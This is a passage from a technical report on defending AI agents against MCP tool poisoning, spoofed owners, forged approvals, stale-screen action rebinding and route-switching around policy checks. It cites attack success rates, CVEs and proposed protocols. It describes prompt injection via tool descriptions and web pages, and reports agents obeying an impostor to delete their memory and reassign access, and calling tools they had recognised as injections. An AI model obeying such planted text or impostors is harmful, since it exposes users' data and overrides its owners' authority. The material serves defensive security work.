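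Refusing duplicate tool names also works. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports attacks on agents built with 11 common frameworks. One framework, Pydantic AI, would not register a tool whose name was already in use. This stopped the 14 of 45 attacks that reused a legitimate tool's name before anything reached the model. Pydantic AI's overall attack success rate was 16.6%, compared with 23% to 26% for most of the others. However, a hostile server could presumably keep a legitimate tool from loading by copying its name.

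### What a read-only hint is worth

MCP has four behavioural hints, which indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes can destroy something, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. If a server omits a hint, the software should assume the riskier answer.

The specification calls these hints annotations and says that "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers." A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog explains that this wording was a compromise. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, had asked how software could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another contributor, Basil Hosmer, wanted software to ignore hints from untrusted servers. The final text lets each product decide which servers to trust, and most products trust any server that has been installed, so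 anyone who can get a server installed can also get its hints trusted.

The post suggests that a company use hints from its own internal servers in its policy and treat hints from unknown servers as information at best. To guarantee that a tool cannot send data out, it recommends network controls or a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. It is safe to let any hint add an approval request, as Codex does for tools labeled destructive, but unsafe to let hints from unknown servers remove one.

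Claims in a tool's description deserve no more trust than the hints. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) points out that a description can include words like "official" or "secure", or name a reputable company as the tool's provider, and nothing in standard MCP verifies any of this. When an approval prompt displays a malicious tool's description, the user has to decide based on text the attacker wrote.

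### Instructions hidden in a description

Tool poisoning is a form of prompt injection that puts instructions to the model in a tool's definition. The model reads the definition as soon as the software loads it, so the tool can mislead the agent without running. A rule that blocks calls to the tool doesn't prevent this if the model still receives the tool's description.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this works, using 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers and 1,348 test cases. Each test case paired an ordinary request with a poisoned tool. An attack succeeded if the model then proposed to use one of the server's legitimate tools for the attacker's purpose. The table gives the average rates for some of the 20 model settings tested.

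| Model tested in MCPTox | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| o1-mini | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% |
| Phi-4 | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 5.1% |

The average attack success rate across all settings was 36.5%. The low rates mostly belong to weaker models, and they do not show that those models recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in under 3% of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the planted text. In another 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which the test didn't count as a success, though a real victim might. Turning on reasoning raised the success rate against Qwen3-8B from 14.0% to 41.8%.

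The most effective attacks, which succeeded 46.7% of the time on average, kept the user's chosen action and changed one detail, such as the recipient of an email. A rule that checks only the tool's name would allow such a call, because the user did want to use that tool.

MCPTox recorded only what the models proposed, and all its models are now old. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models, most of them newer, and let the tools run. Each agent had access to a legitimate server, a malicious server and a file containing a planted secret. They tried every combination of model, attack and framework, and also used OpenAI's programming interface with no framework, for a total of 9,720 combinations.

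| Model tested in July 2026 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Differences between the two tables don't measure progress. DeepSeek-R1 appears in both, at 70.9% and 3.6%, so the choice of attacks and the set-up must matter a great deal. Models can be compared fairly within the newer test, where newer models didn't always do better. Anthropic's newer models did far better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as its predecessor.

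The overall attack success rate was 22.9%, but the secret verifiably reached the attacker's server in only 12% of the successes. In about half of the successes, the agent made a call aimed at that server through a stand-in tool that recorded the call without sending anything. A real attacker's tool would have sent it. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapted them to a particular model might achieve a success rate above 0.4%. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection and then made the call anyway.

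None of the frameworks inspected descriptions for instructions or compared them with earlier versions. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of the problem to four vendors, who rejected all five. The researchers also built a scanner that looks for suspicious patterns in the text. It caught 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly rejected 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. A company can use such a scanner to decide which definitions to read most carefully, but someone still has to read them all.

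Reading a tool's definition helps only if the reviewer sees everything the model will receive. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) concerns invisible characters, which an approval screen doesn't show but the software still delivers to the model. Invisible and encoded text may be a minor threat to current models, since Shaikh and Montaruli's Unicode attack failed in all 209 runs. But rejecting any definition that contains invisible characters is easy, and a legitimate tool has little reason to use them.

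### An approval that survived a change of program

The best-documented failure after approval occurred in Cursor. A Cursor project can include a settings file that lists MCP servers by name, with the command that starts each one. Cursor asked the user to approve each server once. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied this approval to the name alone. If someone later changed the command, Cursor ran the new one each time the user opened the project, without asking again.

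MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the official record of the flaw, rates it 7.2 out of 10 ("high") and lists Cursor versions 1.2.4 and earlier as affected. An attacker needed permission to change files in a code repository the victim was using, or another way to write files on the victim's machine. Most strangers would not have had that access, but a dishonest contributor or someone with a stolen account could have. On 4 August 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added an assessment to the record that listed no known exploitation.

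Charikov and colleagues at the security company Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The researchers confirmed that any change to a server's entry, even an added space, now brings up the approval prompt again.

The fix ties the approval to the text of the entry instead of its name. This is much better, but if the command fetches the latest release of a program, the program can still change while the entry stays the same. Similarly, if the entry gives the address of a remote server, the operator can replace the software at that address at any time.

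### How ETDI would sign a definition

Bhatt and colleagues proposed the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) in June 2025 to deal with both impostors and later changes. It would add signatures to MCP in this way:

1. The publisher creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret, and makes the public one available to agents' software, for example through a trusted registry.
2. The publisher writes a complete definition, including the description, the input and output formats, a version number and the permissions that the tool needs, and signs all of it with the private key.
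3. The agent's software verifies the signature with the public key. If the signature is missing or wrong, the software can hide the tool, warn the user or refuse to run it.
4. On first meeting the tool, the software asks the user to approve it, then stores the version number, the permissions and a hash of the definition.
5. From then on, the software compares each definition it receives with the stored one. A new version needs a new approval. If the content has changed but the version number hasn't, the software records possible tampering and also asks again. For an older version, the company's policy decides.

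In short, the software can skip the question only if

Verify(K, D, S) = true and H(D) = h

where D is the definition the server has just sent, S its signature, K the publisher's public key, H the hash function and h the hash stored at the last approval. The version number is part of D, so changing it changes the hash too.

As with an application's code signature, a valid signature on a tool's description proves that the holder of a particular key signed exactly that text. It identifies the publisher only if the software checking it has the right public key. It does not prove that the description is true or free of hidden instructions, because a dishonest publisher can sign a false description.

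It also proves little about the program behind the definition. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that is harmless at first. Weeks later, its provider alters the program to search the user's documents for financial information but keeps the same name and version number. If the provider left the definition alone, both conditions in the formula would still hold. ETDI lets a definition include a hash of the technical contract for the service behind the tool. The hash would reveal a changed interface, but the program can change its behaviour without changing its interface. Software that enforces the declared permissions would stop the wallpaper tool by refusing it access to documents.

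Bhatt and colleagues published sample code, but their paper reports no tests against attacks. They acknowledge that publishers would have to manage keys, that checks would slow calls down, and that frequent requests for approval could wear users out. The tool definition in the July 2026 specification still has no field for a signature. A company can adopt the most useful part, storing a hash of each approved definition, without anyone else's cooperation.

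### Fixed versions and registries

If an MCP server runs on the company's own machines, the company can fix its version, so the program changes only when an administrator installs a new release. The company can also record the program's hash to make sure the release is the one the administrator reviewed. This closes the gap that ETDI leaves, but updates have to be done by hand. The company can't do this with a remote server, because the server's operator decides what runs there.

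Stacklok, a software company, suggests that a curated registry could check each server's source code to confirm, for example, that a tool marked read-only writes nothing. The label would then be a verified fact instead of an unverified claim from an unknown developer, at least for the code the registry examined. The registry would have to repeat the check for every release, and for a remote server it would also need a way to confirm that the operator runs the code it examined.

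A listing in an open registry means much less. Shen and colleagues cite community reports of poisoned descriptions and imitation names in the public registries Smithery and Glama. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) maps existing defences onto the parts of an MCP system and finds that most protect individual tools, while registries and the supply chain have comparatively little protection.

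The table compares these measures by the problem each one addresses.

| Measure | Same or similar name | False claim | Hidden instructions | Change after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix chosen by the company and tied to the server's address | Separates identical names | No help | No help | No help |
| Stored hash of the approved definition | Detects a substitute whose definition differs | No help | Blocks any added after the review | Detects a changed definition, but not a changed program |
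| Signed definition | Identifies the publisher, if the software has the right key | No help | No help if the publisher is dishonest | Detects changes by anyone without the key |
| Fixed version of a local program | No help | No help | Keeps new ones out of a program that has passed review | Prevents it until the next update |
| Curated registry | Helps if it rejects imitations | Helps if it reads the code | Helps if it reads the definitions | Helps only if it reviews every release |

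### Tools offered by web pages

WebMCP, a newer, related protocol, lets a website offer tools directly to an agent in the browser. For instance, a shop could provide a tool for applying a coupon so the agent wouldn't have to find the right box on the page. Nobody installs these tools or approves them in advance, and a page can add or remove them while the agent is working.

In June, Chrome for Developers (2026) published Google's guidance for building such agents, which warns of hostile instructions in tool definitions and in tool results, which may include other users' comments. It recommends limiting the agent to origins relevant to the task, capping the length of tool results, and asking the user to confirm actions. It also suggests having a second model compare each planned call with the user's request, usually without seeing the untrusted text.

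The weakest recommendation comes from Chrome for Developers, which tells agents to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or read-only hint clearly states otherwise. The default is sensible, but the exception lets a hostile page turn it off with a false description or hint, which the same guidance warns about. The MCP specification's requirement that the hint come from a trusted server would be better here too.

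*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang et al., 2026) tests what happens if an attacker controls a third-party script, such as advertising code, on a legitimate site. The tests used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks, including writing a sales report and paying for an online order. When the script registered a malicious tool under a legitimate tool's name before the site could register the real one, all three models called it and gave away data every time. Adding an extra tool, described as a required step, worked in 59% of runs. The agents still finished the user's task 81% of the time in that test, so a user would often have no reason to suspect an attack.

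The evidence on read-only hints is mixed. In a smaller experiment on one task, models called the malicious tool in 87% of runs when it was marked read-only, with no other persuasion. Across all four tasks, a read-only hint worked only 6% of the time. The tool's name may explain some of the 87%, because it suggested an official audit function and the neutral tool used for comparison had a different name.

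Lee and colleagues then added two defences. One ties each tool to the origin that registered it and rejects a tool with the same name from another origin. The other limits what data a third party's tool can receive. Each reduced successful data theft to zero for the attacks it targeted, although the models still called the malicious tools in most attempts.

Applying the first defence in a real browser may be harder, because a third-party script normally runs under the origin of the page that loads it. The browser would have to record which script registered each tool, as Lee and colleagues recommend. They simulated the defence outside the browser and used a substitute for Chrome's version of WebMCP. Until browsers keep such records, approving a site's WebMCP tools also means trusting every script the site loads.

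### The expense assistant's tool rule

Suppose that an outside company runs the receipt service at receipts.example.org. The expense assistant's tool rule could become:

4. The agent may call receipt_lookup without asking only on the MCP server at exactly HTTPS, receipts.example.org, port 443. An administrator must first read and approve the tool's full definition. The agent's software gives the model this approved copy and no other outside tool's definition. Before each call, the software fetches the server's current definition and suspends the tool if anything in it has changed. A call may contain only a receipt number in the expected format. The tool's description and hints never count in favour of permission.

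The address replaces a self-declared name with an origin the software can verify through the site's certificate. The software has to fetch a fresh copy of the definition because the July 2026 specification lets it cache the tool list for a period the server suggests. The specification also lets a server offer different tools to different logins, so the administrator should review the definition with the same kind of account employees use.

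Withholding every other tool definition, including those of any WebMCP tools the claims portal might add, keeps a poisoned description away from the model. Suspending the tool after any change will sometimes stop work over a corrected typo. The administrator, who can compare the two versions, should decide whether to restore the tool, rather than an employee in the middle of a claim.

The administrator must also check whether the tool only reads data. If the receipts are in the company's own storage, the company can give the service a read-only login, and the claim in the description no longer matters. Otherwise the company is relying on the operator's honesty, and a change to the operator's program could go unnoticed. In that case, the limit on what a call may contain would keep the tool from collecting much more than receipt numbers through its calls, but the operator could still return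 a false total. Even an honest operator will pass on whatever a supplier has written on a receipt, including any instructions to the agent.

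## Checking who gave the instruction or the approval

The expense assistant's rules assume that an employee started the task and that, when a rule requires the assistant to ask for approval, the same employee answers. But an outsider may pose as the employee or forge an approval. A real employee may also approve something different from what the prompt describes.

### The impostor who changed channels

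In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) report a two-week experiment in which twenty researchers tested AI agents and tried to break them. The agents had email accounts, could run commands, and talked to people on Discord, a chat service. Each agent had an owner who had set it up and had authority over it. A researcher named Chris owned an agent called Ash, which ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

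Someone other than Chris repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The person then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again because it noticed that the account's user ID, which doesn't change with the display name, was the same as before.

The impostor then opened a private channel with Ash, where the agent could not see the earlier conversation. This time Ash relied on the display name and the tone of the messages, and accepted the impostor as its owner. On the impostor's instructions, it prepared to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and tool settings, and reassigned administrative access.

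One incident doesn't show how often spoofing would succeed, and another model might have been more careful. But Ash had used the user ID correctly in the first channel, so the failure came from leaving the model to decide whether to check the ID.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent can check the sender's ID against it in every channel. They note that this works only within Discord, and that some other services may offer no stable ID. Their agents could also edit their own instructions, so anyone who fooled an agent once might have been able to replace the owner's ID. It would be safer to keep that ID in a file the agent cannot edit and have ordinary code compare it with the sender's ID before a message reaches the model.

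In another case, a researcher who was not the owner persuaded Ash, without using a false name, to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to store a link to it. The researcher could still edit the document and later added new rules. Ash followed them and removed several people from the server. If an agent takes standing instructions from a document, anyone who can edit that document can instruct the agent.

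### Why an account number is stronger than a name

A display name is self-declared. Its holder can change it at any time, and on many services two people can use the same one. An account number is a registered identifier, which the service assigns to one account and the holder cannot change. To send a message under someone else's number, an impostor has to get into that person's account or compromise the service.

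The sender of an email can write any name and address in the "From" line. The receiving mail system can often verify the domain, but only if the domain's owner has set this up. Even a verified domain may be a lookalike of a trusted one.

| What the software checks | What an impostor needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Display name or writing style | An account with the same name | The real person may change their name, which locks them out |
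| Email address, with the domain verified | Access to the mailbox, or to the domain's mail system | Someone may approve a lookalike domain by mistake |
| Account number on a chat service | Access to the account | The person may have left the company, or may never have had the authority |
| Company login, repeated when the person approves an action | The person's login details, and their security key if the company requires one | The person may misunderstand what they are approving |

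None of these checks shows what the account holder is allowed to do. The company has to record that separately and update it when someone changes jobs.

### Clicks that no user made

Software often treats a click as evidence of what a person wants, but scripts can also produce clicks. Claude for Chrome had nine built-in tasks that a button on the claude.ai website could start. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that the extension did not check the browser's flag that distinguishes a user's click from a scripted one. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, showed that the extension accepted a scripted click as genuine.

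To exploit this, an attacker needed another extension in the same browser with access to claude.ai pages. That extension could start any of the nine tasks but not write its own prompt. The tasks could still reach private data, because Claude may have access to connected services such as Gmail, Google Docs, Google Calendar and Salesforce, according to the vulnerability tracker OffSeq.

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high by default, but critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking". In that mode, now called "Skip all approvals", a forged click could lead Claude to read the data without asking the user.

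Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May 2026, and Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day. TechRadar reported that the vulnerable code had not changed in eight updates and was still in version 1.0.80, released on 7 July. According to OffSeq, Anthropic was tracking the report as part of a broader issue. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reports that the extension left beta in August. A company that uses the extension should ask Anthropic which version first rejects artificial clicks.

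The restriction to nine tasks was already an improvement. LayerX, another security company, had found that an extension with no special permissions could send Claude any prompt and get around its requests for confirmation. Claude's extension trusted messages from claude.ai without checking whose code on the page had sent them. Koi's ShadowPrompt finding, described earlier, also involved too much trust in a website's name. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic's first fix for the LayerX flaw blocked these commands in the extension's standard mode, but that an attacker could get around the fix by switching to a privileged mode without the user's knowledge.

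Other companies' products have had similar problems. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes BragJack, Forever Security's name for attacks on Gemini Live in Chrome, Perplexity Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. In each product, the part that acts inside the browser accepts commands from a trusted page run by the vendor. A hostile extension with two common permissions could alter that page and send commands that appeared to come from the vendor. The extension could control the agent in every product except Gemini Live in Chrome, where it could read local files and turn on the camera and microphone.

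Unit 42, a security research group at Palo Alto Networks, published its own account of the Chrome flaw, CVE-2026-0628, which Google fixed in version 143.0.7499.192 in January 2026. Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw, CVE-2026-55945, in version 150.0.4078.48 on 2 July. The findings about the other three products rest on Forever Security's account. All five attacks were demonstrations, and The Hacker News reports no known use against real victims.

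An outsider who can only send email cannot carry out these extension attacks. A company can make them much harder by giving the agent its own browser profile and allowing no other extensions there. That would not protect against a flaw in the browser itself. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues examined two agentic browsers and seven extensions. They found that an attacker who had taken over the process displaying a web page could inject prompts into all of them. Taking over that process normally requires a serious browser vulnerability, so installing browser updates quickly also matters.

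Checking that a click is real would have stopped the artificial clicks in Manifold's test, but it would not show that the person knew what they were clicking on.

### The macOS prompt that named the wrong app

Until May 2025, a program could make macOS show a permission prompt in another program's name and apply the user's answer to a third. *Can You Really Trust That Permission Pop-Up On macOS?* (wts.dev), by the researcher who found the flaw, explains that macOS used one part of the request to choose the name in the prompt and another to choose which program received the permission, without checking that the two matched.

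The flaw, CVE-2025-31250, affected permissions for the microphone and camera, among others. It also affected prompts for access to certain folders, but other file protections in macOS made this less useful to an attacker. The attacker needed to have a program on the Mac already, and the user still had to click "Allow". But a microphone request that appeared just as the user opened Voice Memos could have looked normal.

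Apple fixed the flaw in macOS Sequoia 15.5. It released Sonoma 14.7.6 and Ventura 13.7.6 on the same day without the fix, and later told the researcher that it would not patch those older systems. A Mac still running Sonoma or Ventura is a poor choice for running an agent whose safety depends on these prompts.

The replaced copy of Signal in Mysk's test also produced a misleading prompt, but the permission at least went to the program that had taken Signal's place. With CVE-2025-31250, a user could read the prompt carefully and answer sensibly, and macOS could still apply the answer to an unrelated program.

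An agent's approval prompt can misstate what the user is approving. Suppose the model writes "Submit the train fare of $42?" and, once the user approves, the software submits whatever is in the form. If a supplier's email has misled the model, the form may contain $420. The software should take the amount in the prompt from the data it is about to send, and cancel the approval if that data changes.

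### What people notice about security labels

Even an accurate prompt protects people only if they read it, and research on websites suggests that many may not. In *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Rachna Dhamija, J. D. Tygar and Marti Hearst showed 22 people 20 websites and asked which were fraudulent. The most convincing forgery fooled 90% of them. About 23% ignored the address bar and the browser's other security indicators. The participants knew they were looking for fakes, so people browsing normally would probably have noticed less.

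Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues tested bank customers in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007). When the researchers removed the signs of an HTTPS connection, nobody withheld their password. The bank's site also displayed an image each customer had chosen, meant to show that the site was genuine. When the researchers removed it, 23 of the 25 participants using their own accounts still entered their passwords.

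Browsers used to display a company's name next to the web address if the company had bought an extended validation certificate, for which a certificate authority checked its legal identity. But company names are not unique. In 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll incorporated a company in Kentucky called Stripe, Inc, the same name as a well-known payments company, and obtained a valid certificate in that name.

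In September 2019, Google moved the company name from Chrome's address bar to a panel that users had to open. It had concluded from its own research and earlier studies that the name did not protect users as intended, because they did not seem to act more cautiously when it was missing. A small publisher name in the corner of an agent's approval prompt may also fail to protect users.

Warnings that interrupt people can work better. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings. People clicked through about a quarter of Chrome's malware and phishing warnings, but 70% of its warnings about website certificates. The warnings differed in wording and design, so frequency alone cannot explain the gap. Still, the malware result suggests that people don't click through every warning they see.

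### How people answer an agent's questions

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people what data they would let a future assistant share in various imagined situations. Participants often gave the assistant too much access or too little. Their choices depended on the situation, the kind of data and how much they cared about privacy.

The researchers argue that an agent may need so many pieces of data that asking about each one would wear users out, so they trained a system to predict the answers. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time when it answered only with high confidence. Such a system could remove some routine questions, but being wrong in about one of every seven decisions is too often for bank details. It may also learn a user's habit of sharing too much. The participants responded to scenarios on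 a website, so the study cannot show how carefully they would read a real prompt in the middle of a task.

Anthropic reported in a March 2026 post about Claude Code's auto mode that users approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the requests deserved approval. Most probably did, so a careful user might have approved nearly as many.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while people with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Some of them seem to have replaced step-by-step approval with general supervision. That may catch a coding mistake that shows up on the screen, but it offers little protection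 from an instruction the user can't see.

An attacker can also cause approval fatigue deliberately. In September 2022, someone who had an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, and the contractor eventually accepted one, which let the attacker in.

A question caused by an attack is hard to notice when almost all the others are harmless, though no particular number of prompts marks the point where people stop reading. Suppose an agent asks an employee 50 questions a day, and one in 10,000 comes from an attack. The employee would see an attack about once every 200 working days. If better rules cut the total to two questions a day without removing the one from the attack, the employee would see one attack among 400 questions. Attacks would still be rare, but the employee could give each question far more attention.

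A company should suspect that its approval prompts no longer protect anyone if employees answer faster than they could read them, or if nobody ever refuses. Adding more warning text would probably make things worse. It is better to let ordinary code handle the routine cases it can verify, to block actions the agent never needs, and to ask employees only about the rest.

### What a prompt should show, and where

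A web page should never draw the approval prompt for an action that affects the user's security. Kaspersky's *AI sidebar spoofing* describes a hostile browser extension that drew a convincing copy of Comet's assistant inside the page. The copy sent the user's questions to a real language model, so most answers looked normal, but it could change selected ones. Such an extension could also draw a fake approval box or cover a genuine one in the page.

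The agent's software or the operating system should display the approval prompt in a place that web pages and extensions cannot alter. Windows does something similar when a program requests administrator rights. By default, it dims the screen and shows the request on a separate "secure desktop", which ordinary programs cannot control.

An agent also has to be unable to answer its own approval prompts. If it can click "Allow", an outsider who has misled it can get it to approve the request too. Sending the request to the employee's phone avoids this, as long as the agent cannot operate the phone or read its notifications.

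The prompt should contain what the person needs in order to spot a mistake:

- the exact action and its important details, such as the amount and the recipient, taken from the data the software is about to send
- the website's origin or the application's verified publisher, instead of a page title or logo
- any outside material the agent has read since the person's last instruction, such as a supplier's email
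- how long the approval will last, which should normally be for that action only.

The approval prompt should leave out the model's argument for approval, since hostile text may have influenced it. If the person needs to see a supplier's message or a tool's description, the software should put it in a separate box and name its source. If nobody answers, the action should not go ahead.

For a few serious actions, the company could ask the employee to type the amount or the last digits of the destination account. Typing takes longer than clicking a button and makes it harder to approve without looking. If the agent asked for this on every claim, typing the details would become another habit.

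### A fifth rule for the expense assistant

The company's policy had no rule about who could instruct the agent or approve its actions. It could add this one:

5. The agent's software starts a task only for an employee who has signed in through the company's login system, and recognises that employee by account number. When another rule calls for approval, the software sends a request to the employee's phone with the claim number, amount, recipient and website origin, all taken from the data it is about to submit. It accepts an answer only from the same employee's account. The approval covers one action and expires if any of those details change. Nothing in an email, web page, receipt or tool result counts as an approval.

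An email signed with the finance director's name therefore cannot start a task or approve a payment, though it could still mislead the model during a task that an employee has started. If a director wants an assistant to file claims for them, an administrator should add the assistant's account number to the policy so that the two don't have to share a login.

Routine claims that pass the submission rule's checks would not produce a request, so the employee should receive few of them. A supplier might still find a way to make the checks fail repeatedly, which would send the employee one request after another. If the employee refuses the same claim twice, the software should suspend the claim and notify an administrator instead of asking a third time.

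## Tying permission to the action and its effect

The expense assistant's five rules now check an exact origin, a signed program, a particular button, an approved tool definition and an employee's account. The assistant can still do the wrong thing when all of these checks are accurate. The amount on a form may change after the model has read it. The portal may accept the same claim from a script that no rule covers. The genuine portal will still display whatever a supplier has written, and that text can influence the assistant. Preventing these failures requires rules about what an action will do and what influenced it.

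### A tap that lands in the wrong app

Programmers have known about the check-to-use gap for decades. As Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Atomicity for Agents*, a privileged program might check that a user is allowed to open a file and then open it by name. Between those steps, an attacker can make the name point to a different file. Programmers usually prevent this by getting a direct reference to the file at the start and using it throughout, or by having the operating system check and open the file in a single step. An agent normally can't do either, and browsers offer no standard way to freeze a page while the model processes it.

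In *Mind the Gap* (January 2026), Qian, Qian and colleagues tested six open-source Android agents, including AutoGLM, Droidrun and Mobile-Agent-v3. The average time between looking at the screen and tapping it ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task. Their attack, action rebinding, uses that time to bring a different app to the front, so that a tap meant for one app lands in another. The attacker needs an app on the phone, but that app requires no dangerous permissions, and none of the 67 malware scanners on VirusTotal flagged it.

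Redirecting a single tap worked every time on all six agents. The researchers also tried 15 complete tasks, such as sending a text message, deleting files and buying something online. At least 10 of the 15 worked on each agent, and all 15 worked on Droidrun and Mobile-Agent-v3. Confirmation dialogs gave some protection. The agents rejected 59 of 60 dialogs that looked out of place, but when the previous screen had made the request seem reasonable, they accepted between 3 and 10 out of 10, depending on the agent.

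Restricting an agent to named apps made the attack more reliable. The agent treated the unexpected app as an error and returned to the malicious one, which could then try again. The restriction influenced where the agent went, but nothing checked which app received each tap, which Qian and colleagues identify as a root cause. They do not test a remedy, but they conclude by calling for defences that ensure "context integrity", meaning that the agent acts on the same screen it looked at.

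A check before every click, like the one in the expense assistant's application rule, would probably have stopped most of these redirected taps, but not those that landed in another app on the allowlist.

### Looking again before the click

The gap is about as long on desktop computers. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) timed an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks and measured a mean of 6.51 seconds. Xu's remedy takes a new screenshot immediately before each click and compares it with the one the model saw, first around the target and then across the rest of the screen. It also looks for suspicious new windows. If anything fails the comparison, the software cancels the click. (The check for visual confused deputies, described earlier, asks whether the model picked the right button, while Xu's asks only whether the screen is still the same.)

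With Claude, this stopped all 180 attempts to change the screen visibly during the gap, and it took less than a tenth of a second. It raised no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. The software cancels a click if changes away from the target cover just 0.2% of the screen. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, that is the area of a square about 64 pixels wide, so an ordinary new-message notification could cancel a click.

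When a change left no visible trace, such as one that alters where a form sends its data, the check stopped only 1 attempt in 45, and that was by coincidence.

Jiang and colleagues monitor the page itself for such changes. While the model is planning, the browser reports changes to the page's structure, text and layout. If it has reported any when the agent is ready to act, the software cancels the action and alerts the user. This reduces the exposed time from seconds to around a hundred milliseconds. A page monitor can't detect changes in another program's window, so an agent that works in both browsers and desktop applications needs both checks.

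In their tests, each of ten open-source agents failed on at least one kind of page change. Agents that targeted a particular element instead of a point on the screen often coped when the layout moved, but they still failed when a value changed. In one test, the user wanted a ticket for at most $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning, but the "Buy" button was still the correct target. Software therefore has to check the amount of a payment as well as the target. The best place to do this is the server that records the payment, because it can check and act in one step.

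### The same effect by another route

Zhu and Wang (2026) designed a system around this kind of final check in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, published in October. In their example, an agent is allowed to grant read access to one code repository. A policy checks grants made through the dialog box, but an equivalent command reaches the same database without that check. Claude Code's exemption for Finder left a similar way around its approval list.

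Their protocol works like this:

1. Before anyone uses the agent, the company lists every route to each effect it wants to control. It starts where the effect becomes permanent, such as a payments database, and works backwards to every button, command, script and tool that can reach it. Software verifies that each listed route passes through a checkpoint.
2. When the agent requests an action, the software converts the request into a standard description of its effect. The description has ten fields, including who is acting, what they are doing, to what, for which recipient and in what quantity. A click and a command with the same effect get the same description, so the policy treats them alike.
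3. If the policy allows the effect, the software issues a single-use ticket. The ticket records the effect, the exact route, the current version of the target, and the effects that the system has already carried out.
4. When the agent uses the ticket, the software converts the request again and compares everything with the ticket and with the target as it now stands.
5. The system that carries out the action returns a receipt. If no receipt arrives, the software records the outcome as unknown and looks up what happened. Sending the same request again cannot carry out the action twice.

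The comparison in step 4 comes down to a short condition. The action goes ahead only if

E′ = E, R′ = R, S′ = S, H′ = H, and the ticket is unused and has not expired

where E is the effect on the ticket, R the route, S the state of the target and H the history of earlier effects. The marked letters are the same four things at the moment of execution. The software also checks again that the policy still allows the effect.

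A ticket for the graphical interface doesn't work on the command line, even if the effect is the same, because the two interfaces may fill in missing details differently. If the agent tries to use it there, the software cancels the ticket and the agent has to request a new one. The history is there to catch permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one. An agent might read a confidential document on the screen and then use a messaging tool to send its contents to an outsider, and neither request would look wrong by itself.

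Zhu and Wang's reference version covers 12 families of effects, such as deleting a document or making a ledger entry. Each is available through five interfaces (graphical, command line, API, script and MCP), for a total of 60 routes. They ran 1,732 scenarios through two versions of the system, and all of them ended as specified. To see which parts mattered, they also calculated how simpler rules would have performed. A guard on the graphical interface alone would have classified 33.3% of the scenarios correctly, compared with 83.1% for a shared policy across all five interfaces. The shared policy would have misclassified 292 scenarios in which the agent switched routes, the target changed before execution, or permitted actions combined into a forbidden disclosure.

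The perfect score shows that the protocol does what its designers specified, in scenarios they also wrote. They have not tested it in a real product with a real agent, so the score is weak evidence of how it would perform there. The guarantees also cover only the routes that the company declares. If the company forgets to declare an old import script, that script remains as open as before, and the software cannot discover it. The software also refuses doubtful requests, so it will block some legitimate work.

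### Labels that follow the data

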